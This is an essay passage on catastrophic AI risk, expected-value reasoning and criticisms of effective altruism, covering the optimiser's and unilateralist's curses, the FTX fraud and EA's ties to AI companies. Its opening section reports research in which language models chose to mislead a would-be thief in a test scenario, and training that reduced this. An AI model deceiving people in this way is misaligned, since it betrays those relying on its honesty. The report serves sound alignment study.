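In late 2023, AE Studio, a software company in Los Angeles, argued that alignment researchers had explored only a small part of the possible solutions, and began using profits from its consulting business to test neglected ones. If 20 independent ideas each had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be about 18%. The true chance is probably lower, because many of the ideas could fail together if methods that work on today's models do not work on a superintelligence.

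One of AE Studio's ideas comes from neuroscience. Unusually altruistic people seem to respond to other people's pain much as they do to their own. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues therefore trained language models to process sentences about themselves and about others in a similar way. They told each model that a man wanted to steal one of two objects in separate rooms, and asked which room it would send him to. Mistral 7B tried to mislead him 73.6% of the time before the training and 17.2% afterwards. In two larger models, the rate fell from 100% to 9.3% and 2.7%.

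This simple method had large effects, and few other researchers would have tried it. But the models may have learned only to answer as if Bob's question were about their own preferences. A capable AI also has to distinguish itself from others to be useful. And nobody knows whether the effect would persist in a system with strong reasons to deceive.

Jacob Tsimerman is betting that mathematicians, a neglected group of researchers, can help make AI safe. He won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in July 2026 and soon afterwards co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that it will develop methods to quantify AI's risks. Tsimerman also wants to study the numbers inside an AI to work out what it has learned. He told Be Giant, in *Canada’s star mathematician races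 to help establish safe superintelligence*, that nobody yet has the right ideas for building a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are used to working without answers. To save time, the institute will sometimes publish lecture notes and blog posts without waiting for peer review.

The institute has no results yet because its first full research term begins in January 2027. The approach is not entirely new. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs that an AI would act safely in it, and the British research agency ARIA took this up as one of its original areas. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* brought researchers together for six weeks in late 2025. A proof can be only as good as the model of the world it uses, and nobody has a mathematical definition of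 harm that covers everything people care about.

The institute could be worth funding even if it is very unlikely to succeed. Even if the risk of extinction is only 1%, a $100 million institute would need only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding something that removes the whole risk to match the imaginary programme. The larger worry is that a proof might arrive after superintelligence, too late to help.

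Neglected technical ideas also have several possible funders. Dickens lists the UK AI Security Institute, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and an industry fund among those that have invited proposals, so if an idea is still unfunded, funders may have rejected it for good reason.

### "Death with dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but most of the post was serious. He thought humanity was very unlikely to survive and that no plan he knew of had a decent chance of changing this. According to *MIRI's “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*, he wanted to solve the problem that people in a nearly hopeless situation often do nothing, when they should do whatever has the best chance of success.

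He suggested that people measure progress by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If p is the probability that humanity survives, this is

log₂(p / (1 − p))

and each doubling of the odds adds one unit. Going from a 0.1% chance to 0.2% therefore counts for about as much as going from 50% to 67%. A researcher who would see the first improvement as going from nothing to nothing can see it as real progress.

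This is a way to stay motivated, but a poor way to choose projects when the probability itself is uncertain. Suppose someone thinks humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%. One project would double the odds, but only if the chance is 0.1%. Another would raise the odds by 10%, but only if the chance is 50%. On Yudkowsky's scale, the first adds about seven times as much on average. But it raises the overall chance of survival by only 0.05 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the second, which is 24 times as much. Even a pessimist should therefore put much of their effort into measures that would help if they are wrong.

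The post's more useful lesson is its warning against what Yudkowsky calls "comfortable improbabilities". Someone who finds the real situation hopeless may assume that one thing will go unusually well and plan for that. When the plan still fails, they add another such assumption, and then another. A plan that needs alignment to be easy, rival companies to stop voluntarily and governments to act in time has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success if each has a 10% chance given the others. A plan that needs only one thing with a 5% chance is 50 times as likely to work. Yudkowsky would rather people kept an accurate picture of the situation and prepared to use any good luck that came.

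Jeffrey Ladish agrees with the strategy but finds the slogan depressing. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he prefers a card-game term for working out which unlikely draws could still win a losing game and playing for those. He accepts that any successful plan against AI risk will probably need several things to go right, and thinks people can reasonably work on one of them even if the others look doubtful. This is different from assuming that the others will go right on their own.

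Readers objected that people facing AI risk, unlike a card player who knows what is left in the deck, do not know what options remain and might ruin a better chance they had not noticed. One added that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem. Ladish replied that most violent or extreme plans are bad and would not work.

### Making people more intelligent

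Enhancing human intelligence is a long-shot strategy for people who think today's researchers cannot solve alignment. Its supporters hope parents could one day choose or edit embryos so that some children grow up to be far more intelligent than anyone alive today and could solve the problem. *FAQ: Isn’t AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) calls this one of the best ways to reduce the danger from AI.

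Present methods are far from achieving it. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the best-scoring of ten embryos would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Editing many genes at once might do much more, but nobody has shown it to be safe, and most countries with rules on the subject forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

The main objection to human enhancement is that it would take too long. A commenter on *New cause area* points out that an enhanced child born today would not start doing research for 20 to 25 years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development.

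Supporters reply that nobody should be so sure of the date. If there is a 10% chance that superintelligence is more than 30 years away, enhancement still has a tenth of the benefit it would have if that delay were certain. They also concede that a pause is the top priority and present enhancement as a way to use the time it would gain. The strategy therefore depends on at least two unlikely things, a very long delay and a large, safe increase in intelligence. It also depends on what the enhanced people choose to do, since some might build dangerous AI faster. Medical uses could justify research into whether the methods are safe, but as a defence against AI the strategy makes sense only alongside a serious attempt to slow AI development.

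### Comparison with ordinary safety measures

Slowing AI down was an unusual proposal when Yudkowsky called for it in 2023, but it is now part of ordinary politics. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* says Amodei is one of them. Short delays and waiting periods are becoming conventional, at least at Anthropic. A worldwide halt lasting decades, with inspectors and a ban on research, is still far outside what any government or company does.

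Ordinary safety measures are easier to justify because they cost little. Model evaluations test whether a system has dangerous abilities before it is widely released. Regulation can require companies to run those tests and fix the problems they find. Incident reporting informs others of failures that a company might prefer to keep private. A California law, for example, generally gives AI developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state.

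People who disagree about a halt often agree on these measures. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks of each leading model, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as their own staff. Lifland, who wants a pause as soon as possible, supports all three measures. Amodei also welcomes the hotline that the United States and China have set up for AI incidents.

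These measures work only if someone can recognise the danger and act on it. An evaluation that finds a dangerous ability achieves little if the company can release the model anyway, so both men want governments to have the power to block it. But Lifland expects constant disputes about which models are too dangerous, because the science of judging that is immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is cruder, but inspectors can check it without agreeing on what a model might do.

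Modest rules may also make stricter ones easier to pass. Dickens briefly reviewed past cases and found that weak regulation had led to strong regulation more often than not, though sometimes the opposite happened. Inspectors who learn to monitor chips for a 60-day waiting period would be far better prepared to enforce a longer halt. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can therefore support testing and incident reporting for their own sake, while someone who puts it at 50% has reason to support them and also press for a halt.

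## The danger of acting on one's own estimates

The argument's sixth premise is that acting on these estimates does not do greater harm. This premise can be false even when everyone involved is honest and good at arithmetic. Someone who makes a sincere estimate can still back a worthless project, publish something dangerous or lose all the money they meant to give away.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

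Suppose a donor compares ten programmes, each of which would save 100 lives. The donor doesn't know this and has to estimate. The estimates are as often too high as too low, and their errors have a standard deviation of 30 lives. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 146, even though the donor has not been careless or biased, because the programme with the highest estimate is the one the donor overestimated most.

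This effect, the optimiser's curse, grows with the size of the errors. If a list includes malaria nets and plans to prevent extinction, the estimates for the plans have much larger errors, so some plans would probably rank highest even if they were no better than the nets. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses the effect in charity and the corrections that Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, and Luke Muehlhauser proposed.

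Karnofsky made his case in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) using a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would choose the older one. A website that ranks beers adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Under the same rule, the new restaurant scores 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

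A charity estimate has no count of reviews, so Karnofsky uses the size of its likely error instead. If similar programmes have an average value m with a standard deviation s, and the new estimate is e with an error of t, then

corrected estimate = (m/s² + e/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

The rougher the estimate, the closer the result is to m. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's CEO, did the mathematics for the post.

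Cost-effectiveness varies by multiples, so it makes sense to apply the formula to powers of ten. Suppose true cost-effectiveness varies by a standard deviation of one factor of ten, and someone estimates that a programme is a million times as good as the norm, with an error of three factors of ten. Then m = 0, s = 1, e = 6 and t = 3, which gives

(6/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 0.6

and 10⁰·⁶ is about 4. The programme's median value falls from a million times the norm to four times.

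Before anyone estimates a programme's value, its mean is about 14 times the norm, because a few outstanding programmes pull up the average. The estimate raises the mean to about 43 times the norm, and roughly three quarters of that comes from a 7% chance that the programme is more than 100 times as good as the norm. A donor who maximises expected value should therefore prefer this programme to a well-tested one that is ten times as good as the norm, even though the well-tested one will probably do more good.

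Karnofsky warns that discounts that look cautious may be far too small. If someone assumes a 99.99% chance that the estimate of a million times the norm is worthless, the expected value is still 100 times the norm, more than twice the corrected mean.

The correction depends heavily on how much programmes really differ. If they varied by two factors of ten instead of one, the median would fall only to about 70 times the norm. Toby Ord, replying to the GiveWell post, agreed that people should correct their estimates but denied that the usual bell-shaped curve fits cases like Pascal's mugging, even on a scale of multiples. An example with assumed figures shows why the shape matters. If one programme in 1,000 is a million times as good as the norm, and the rest vary as before, the same estimate implies a 0.6% chance that the programme being assessed is one of these. The median barely changes,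 but the mean rises to over 6,000 times the norm.

The formula rules out taking a huge, rough estimate at face value, but it does not show that preventing extinction is overrated. Whether exceptional programmes exist depends largely on how long humanity could survive and whether future people count.

### Several rough arguments instead of one long chain

Karnofsky thinks people can seldom make this correction with a formula, because nobody knows which past programmes to compare a new one with. He prefers to look for different kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion. In the example above, if four independent methods each gave a million times the norm, the combined error would halve and the median would rise from four to about 70 times the norm. The error would not halve if all four calculations relied on the same guess about the length of humanity's future.

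GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) extends this into a general way of making decisions. EA Forum's *Sequence vs. cluster thinking* quotes its definitions. Sequence thinking makes a best guess at each step of a single model and accepts the result. A donor might multiply the chance of an AI catastrophe by the effect of a grant and the number of future lives, then fund the grant because the product is enormous. Cluster thinking treats that product as one consideration among several. The donor would also ask whether specialists think the work is any good, how similar projects have turned out and whether the plan resembles others that ended badly. Cluster thinking gives a very uncertain argument limited weight, however large the number it produces.

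A donor who limits the weight of every argument could miss the best causes, some of which may be thousands of times better than others. In the comments on the 2011 post, Amodei argued that expected value may be the right goal but a poor working method, just as nobody would explain the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. One reader, Jonah S., replied that intuition is often insensitive to such large differences between causes.

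Amodei's comments also show how experience can mislead. He wrote in 2011 that the existential risks he took seriously were mainly asteroids and nuclear war, and that biological warfare seemed too far off for people to do much about. Judgment based on past experience is least reliable for unprecedented dangers, for which calculations are also roughest. A reasonable donor would use the calculation to decide what to investigate, and demand other evidence before spending much.

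### When one optimist is enough

Errors do more damage when any one person can act for everybody. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several well-meaning people who can each take a step that affects everyone. A harmful step still happens if just one of them misjudges it badly enough.

Suppose the step does one unit of harm, and each of five people estimates its value with an independent error that has a standard deviation of one unit. Each has a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one does is

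1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58

With 20 people, it is 97%. The table compares several rules for the group of five, including how often each would allow a step that does one unit of good.

| Rule | Harmful step happens | Beneficial step happens |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who thinks it good acts | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Anyone who thinks it better than +1 acts | 11% | 97% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

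A vote prevents nearly all the harm with few drawbacks. Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, since one pessimist can stop something useful. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council.

Publishing hazardous information fits the model closely, because nobody can take it back. Suppose five laboratories independently discover how to make a virus spread more easily. If four keep the method secret and one publishes it to help vaccine developers, the result is the same as if all five had published. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which the few governments that knew it had kept secret. The staff believed the benefit of exposing nuclear policy to public scrutiny outweighed the harm of helping other countries build a bomb.

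Before publishing, a scientist can consult others who might hold the same information. Kevin Esvelt did something like this when he took his worries about mirror bacteria to David Relman privately. If consultation is too risky, the scientist should publish only if it would still seem right assuming that no one else with the information was in favour. Others may have made the same discovery and kept quiet for good reason. Institutions can help too. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year. After two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could aid bioweapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous content.

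None of this helps if everyone makes the same mistake. It also matters who votes, because scientists who thought a line of research too dangerous may have left the field, and a poll of those who remain would then be too favourable.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues the contrary, that acting alone has mostly been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to those documents presumably opposed a leak, but it is hard to regret that he ignored them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a fair vote on the leak might have included the public. One failure was Thomas Austin's import of a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, which he thought could do little harm. Australians were still trying to control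 the rabbits' descendants in 1950, using the myxoma virus.

Ellsberg's example is a good reason not to require permission for everything, but it gives much less support to releasing a pathogen's design, because a mistaken release might kill millions, while a mistaken leak about a war does limited damage. Donors face a milder version of the problem. If four informed funders have rejected a project because it might do harm, a fifth should suspect their own optimism before funding it.

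### Betting everything again and again

Some gambles are favourable every time and still ruin almost everyone who keeps accepting them. Suppose a person stakes everything on a bet that doubles their money with a probability of 51% and otherwise loses it all. Each bet raises their expected wealth by 2%. After ten bets, expected wealth has risen by

1.02¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 22%

but the chance of having anything left is only

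0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

One person in about 840 has 1,024 times what they started with, and the others have nothing. Strata of the World (2020) gives a common defence of expected value, that following it does the most good over many decisions. That works when a loss leaves enough to make the next decision, but here a single loss leaves nothing.

The usual remedy is to stake less. In 1956 the physicist John Kelly worked out what fraction of their wealth a bettor should stake to make it grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that pays even money, that fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, in this case 2%. Someone who stakes 2% of their current wealth 10,000 times would typically end up with about seven times their original money.

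A private person has reason to be cautious because a second billion dollars adds little to a comfortable life. For an altruist, a second billion can save roughly as many people as the first if the altruist supplies a small part of a field's money, but not if they supply much of it and each doubling of the field's spending is about equally useful. Suppose a field has $100 million. A donor who provides $1 million of it should accept the 51% bet, because losing would hardly affect the field. A donor who provides $50 million should refuse, because winning would raise the total to $150 million, which is worth about 0.58 of a doubling, while losing would halve the total and so undo a full doubling.

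### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research to earn money to give away. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), recorded that January, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether someone who wants to maximise happiness should be neutral about risk to society as a whole. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that they should. Cowen then offered him a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried accepted, provided that the two Earths could not affect each other. When Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

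The reply is correct for any fixed number of rounds, but someone who never stops is certain to lose. He also had a more practical reason to be cautious, even if he cared only about the good his money did. By 2022 he was, according to 80,000 Hours, the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects, which put him much closer to the donor with half the field's money than to the one with a hundredth of it.

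FTX collapsed in November 2022, after a trade publication obtained a balance sheet that seemed to show Alameda relying too heavily on a token FTX had created. Details then emerged of FTX sending customer deposits to Alameda to cover trading losses and other spending (Fortune, 2024). The sentencing judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Associated Press, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, 2026).

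Bankman-Fried's crime was fraud, and the mathematics of betting neither explains nor excuses it. According to the prosecutors' statement, *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, he told customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and separate while he moved billions of dollars of them to Alameda. He also had colleagues alter FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw almost unlimited amounts. He might have been reckless to bet and lost only his own fortune, but he would have cheated nobody. He would still have deceived his customers if he had promised not to touch their deposits and then secretly put them into safe government bonds, even though the risk would have been small.

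Some of the investments later did very well, including a stake in Anthropic that helped to repay customers. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction. White's *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* quotes the court's finding that whether the assets gained value "is irrelevant as to whether he committed fraud". EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) reports that he has since petitioned the Supreme Court.

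It is harder to judge whether his views on risk led him to commit fraud. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) reproduces a courtroom report in which Judge Lewis Kaplan mentioned the defendant's willingness to gamble with life on Earth, then added that the customers' funds "were not his to use". Someone who thinks only expected value matters has one less reason to respect that limit. But the defendant also spent customers' money on property in the Bahamas, which doesn't seem like a sincere attempt to do the most good.

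### Promises, law and ordinary honesty

The simplest defence of moral limits is that people have rights that a good cause does not override. FTX's customers had not agreed to fund pandemic research or anything else, and the money was theirs even if Sam Bankman-Fried could have spent it better.

People who judge actions only by their results also have reason to accept limits on what they do. A promise is useful because the person who makes it doesn't recalculate later. People wouldn't deposit savings with an exchange that would spend them whenever it found a better use for the money.

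There is also a good chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose someone considers 1,000 lies or frauds for a good cause, of which ten would do more good than harm. They correctly approve nine of the ten but wrongly approve 10% of the other 990, so 99 of their 108 approvals are mistakes. On these assumed figures, even a fairly good judge who concludes that a fraud is justified has a 92% chance of being wrong. They would do better to rule out fraud altogether, unless the nine successes were extraordinarily valuable. Real people may be worse judges, because the liar often gains money or power from the lie. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that humans should refuse to cheat their way to power for the common good, because their minds are prone to invent justifications for it.

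Bostrom and colleagues likewise suggest deferring to laws and customs where these would stop the most optimistic person from deciding for everyone. They admit that this sometimes means deferring to a biased institution, and some laws deserve to be broken. It is therefore sensible to allow rare exceptions, but only with far more support than a favourable estimate by the person who wants one. It helps if that person is willing to defend the act openly. Ellsberg gave himself up and faced trial, whereas Bankman-Fried's scheme could work only while his customers did not know.

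The more likely temptation for people who work on catastrophic risk is to exaggerate it. A campaigner who privately thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction might say 30% to win support for a treaty. If that became common, governments could no longer learn anything from experts' estimates and would have good reason to ignore even an accurate warning.

### Paying for many likely failures

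These limits still allow a donor to back projects that will probably fail. Karnofsky, who argued for relying on strong evidence in 2011, later led Open Philanthropy, and by 2016 he was defending grants with a more than 90% chance of failure. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, an heiress who paid for most of the early work on the contraceptive pill in the 1950s.

Spreading money across many projects reduces the risk of gambler's ruin. A donor who funds 100 independent projects, each with a 1% chance of a great success, has a 63% chance of at least one, compared with 1% for a donor who can afford only one such project. The advantage shrinks if the projects share an assumption that might be wrong, so it makes sense to back rival ideas. It also makes sense to begin with small grants that produce evidence before a larger commitment.

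This approach works best when a failed project costs only the money spent on it. A failed trial of emergency food, for example, leaves people no worse off apart from the expense. In a portfolio of 100 experiments with dangerous pathogens, however, each experiment adds another chance of an accident, and a single accident could outweigh all the successes. Each project of this kind needs its own outside review.

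A long run of failures is also weak evidence of whether the donor is choosing well. If every project has a 1% chance of success, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 will all fail. The 1% estimate would look doubtful only after about 300 failures in a row. With catastrophic risks, even successes may be invisible, since nobody can point to the war or pandemic that a grant prevented. Donors can partly make up for this by writing down in advance what each project should achieve within a year or two, such as a working prototype or a rule that a government adopts, and publishing the results when a project falls short.

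## Criticisms of how effective altruists have put the argument into practice

Effective altruists fund and staff much of the work on catastrophic risk, especially the risk from AI, so critics often attack the argument and the movement together. But someone can accept all six premises and still think effective altruists are badly placed to act on them.

### Who decides which risks matter

Very few people have any say in whether a wealthy donor supports a worldwide halt to AI development or a race to build superintelligence, though either would affect everyone. Cremer and Kemp make the best-known version of this complaint in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They think that studying global catastrophes is vital, but that the field's methods are not yet good enough and may even increase the danger.

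Cremer and Kemp mainly criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which defines existential risk by how much future value humanity could lose. On Bostrom's definition, for example, a peaceful farming civilisation that lasted a million years but never developed further could count as an existential catastrophe because it fell permanently short of its potential, though many people would call it a success. In the 2024 version of the paper, they argue that most of humanity does not share the values behind this approach, and that the approach suits elites who are adding to the risk.

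The movement's members are unrepresentative. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 69% were male, 75% were white and 70% leaned left, with an average age of 32. Funding is also concentrated among a few donors, which can discourage dissent. When her paper with Kemp came out, Cremer wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators in arguments over whether to publish it, partly because people feared that funders would turn against them. If researchers worry about offending donors, the field may look more united than it is.

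Cremer and Kemp also worry that governments could use talk of extinction to justify emergency powers. An obvious example would be an AI treaty that lets inspectors track researchers and computers. Cremer and Kemp propose studying how a catastrophe could happen separately from which futures would be good, bringing a wider range of people into the field, and giving the public more influence over the field's policy recommendations.

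A good reply is that democratic methods suit laws better than grants. A committee that needs broad agreement will tend to fund what is already popular and seldom find a neglected cause. Few voters in 2019 would have funded a biologist to study the dangers of mirror bacteria. This reply convincingly defends projects that harm nobody if they fail, such as trials of emergency food, but not policies that impose large burdens or dangers on everyone. For those, a funder could pay for a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear the evidence and make recommendations, and compare the results with its own staff's choices.

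The democratic criticism therefore counts against particular strategies, including imposing a halt or building superintelligence without public consent. It barely weakens the argument itself, because nobody needs unusual values to object to being killed. In a *Politico* poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

### Political reform and what one donor can change

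In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a 2015 review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, Srinivasan criticises effective altruists for starting with how much good one more person or dollar would do, taking everyone else's behaviour as given. This approach works well for malaria nets, since a net protects a child whatever other donors do, but badly for a strike or a mass movement, which may achieve nothing until many people join. Srinivasan also complains that MacAskill says little about what causes global inequality, and that the word "oppression" appears only once in the book.

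She accepts that effective altruists are committed to whatever does the most good, which could in principle be an anti-capitalist revolution. But she doubts that anyone could do the calculation, which would require estimating the revolution's probability of success and the value of a society unlike any that has existed.

This is an awkward point for people who work on AI risk, because they make estimates of exactly that kind. Someone who is willing to multiply guesses about superintelligence can't dismiss political reform on the grounds that its effects are too hard to measure. Suppose a $50 million campaign has a 2% chance of persuading creditors to cancel debts, which would free $20 billion for health care in poor countries. If that money saved one life for every $20,000, the campaign would save

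0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 expected lives

while $50 million of malaria nets would save about 9,000. If the chance of success were 0.5%, the campaign would save only 5,000. So expected value does not automatically favour small, measurable projects over reform. Donors who prefer such projects are reacting to the weakness of the evidence, and should react in the same way when the weak evidence concerns AI.

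The movement has also paid for more political change than its critics tend to mention. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, lists campaigns to remove lead from paint, to let developers build more housing in American cities and to ban the pesticides that people most often use to kill themselves. (Olvera adds that bans in Sri Lanka cut suicides by about 70%. Most of those bans came before the movement existed, so they are evidence that the strategy works, but the movement can't take credit for them.)

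These examples would not satisfy the philosopher Alice Crary, who objects to donors' power as well as their choices. Crary (2023) argues that the movement, like other large foundations, organises areas of public life undemocratically and diverts money from movements for social change. In the talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) adds that it encourages very rich people to see themselves as history's greatest altruists without asking how wealth came to be so unevenly distributed. Campaigns for cheaper housing do not address that question. But whether the movement diverts money depends on what donors would otherwise have done, and a technology billionaire who stopped buying malaria nets would probably not fund campaigns against billionaires instead.

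The institutional criticism counts mainly against a habit of choosing projects whose results a single donor can trace. It is hard to use as an objection to preventing catastrophes, because the leading proposals against nuclear war and unaligned AI include treaties, laws and inspections. Someone persuaded by Srinivasan has a reason to spend more on these and on organising voters who might demand them.

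### Money and attention for people suffering now

Many critics say that effective altruists' work on speculative dangers has displaced help for people who are poor or ill today. The movement's spokespeople deny this. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI.

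Recent grants by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, are evidence against his view. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) uses a public database to break down the funder's 2025 grants by cause. Of roughly $840 million, nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risk, most of it to AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development.

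Both claims can be true, because the Centre's own figure of more than 60% for global health and development covers many organisations between 2012 and 2023, while Jacobin's covers one funder in one year. GiveWell also raises a great deal from other donors, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion commitment to GiveWell in July 2026 may shift the balance back towards global health. Still, Robinson's description fits the movement's past better than it fits its biggest funder in 2025.

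At $5,500 per life, $490 million spent on malaria nets would save about 89,000 people, if the charities could use that much without their costs rising. To save as many people now alive, the grants for long-term risk would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 92,000. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone could easily believe in a reduction that small. But nobody can check whether the grants achieved it, whereas researchers can count the children saved from malaria.

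Some of the spending is harder to defend on any estimate. Jacobin complains that the money supports a growing circle of conferences, fellowships and think tanks for the movement's own members. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, a very hostile account, Torres (2026) gives the most notorious example, the $18.5 million that the Centre for Effective Altruism's parent organisation spent on a grand house in Oxfordshire for events. The same money would have bought enough bed nets to save about 3,400 lives. The organisation later put the house up for sale.

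Jacobin overreaches when it cites Anthropic's stock market value of about $1.5 trillion to show that AI safety is no longer neglected. Investors value Anthropic because it sells AI, and most of that value has nothing to do with making AI safe.

AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, argued in 2025 that the focus on superintelligence distracts from the harms AI already causes. Crary lists biased algorithms, lost privacy, exploited workers and heavy energy use among these harms, and says that people who fear a rogue AI often try to block rules that address them.

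Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but it did not make them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more throughout. The public can apparently worry about both, but the experiments do not show whether legislators, who can pass only so many bills, or funders, who have limited money, also attend to both.

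The displacement of other causes by AI safety is clearest inside the movement. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post by a worried member, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Their time and talent are no longer available for work on malaria or animal welfare.

These criticisms count against how particular donors have divided their money. They would count against the argument itself only if no available project lowered the risk by enough to compete with malaria nets. Cheap measures against pandemics do not have to compete with nets when a government funds them, because it can buy respirators with money that would never have gone to nets.

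### Ties to the AI industry

Effective altruists helped build the AI companies whose products many of them fear. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, more than a fifth of all donations OpenAI raised, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. When former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to research on existential risk, led its first investment round. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, also invested, and FTX invested $500 million in 2022.

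The personal ties are just as close. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Joseph Carlsmith, whose step-by-step estimate of AI risk is among the best known, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says he will help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

Effective altruists supported AI companies so that careful people would be present when others built dangerous technology. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru (2022) argued that the movement was creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. If she was right, this support raised the risk it was meant to lower. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, so there might well have been a race without the movement's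 support, but probably with one fewer leading competitor. Of everything the movement has done, its support for AI companies is the most serious candidate for an effort that backfired.

The movement will soon have closer financial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic's founders have each promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and other employees have pledged shares worth billions. In *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, Stock (2026) mentions a former employee whose interviewer asked whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He was unsure whether the job depended on his answer.

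Most of the founders' wealth is in Anthropic shares, so the value of their pledges depends on the share price. The pledges are worth $112 billion at the listing price, but would be worth about $75 billion if the company's value fell to $1 trillion. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's value has already fallen closer to that level. A law that halved the share price from its listing level would reduce the pledges by $56 billion. Any charity that hopes for some of this money has a financial reason to prefer mild regulation, even if no donor asks for it.

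In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that the movement can no longer stop the industry because its ties to AI companies are too strong and it is too willing to let machines inherit the future. He argues that humanists should lead instead. The worry about machines inheriting the future arises because some ways of counting value treat happy digital minds as just as good as happy people, so a world in which machines had replaced humanity might not count as a catastrophe.

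Crary makes the broader accusation that longtermism gives AI companies a moral excuse. If building superintelligence is humanity's most important project, present harms look minor, and a company that pursues it can call itself a philanthropist. Some company leaders do talk this way. But the argument from future generations favours caution. In the 2003 paper that Crary identifies as an early case for longtermism, Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. People who count only those now alive have a much better reason to hurry, since those alive today may die before AI can cure them.

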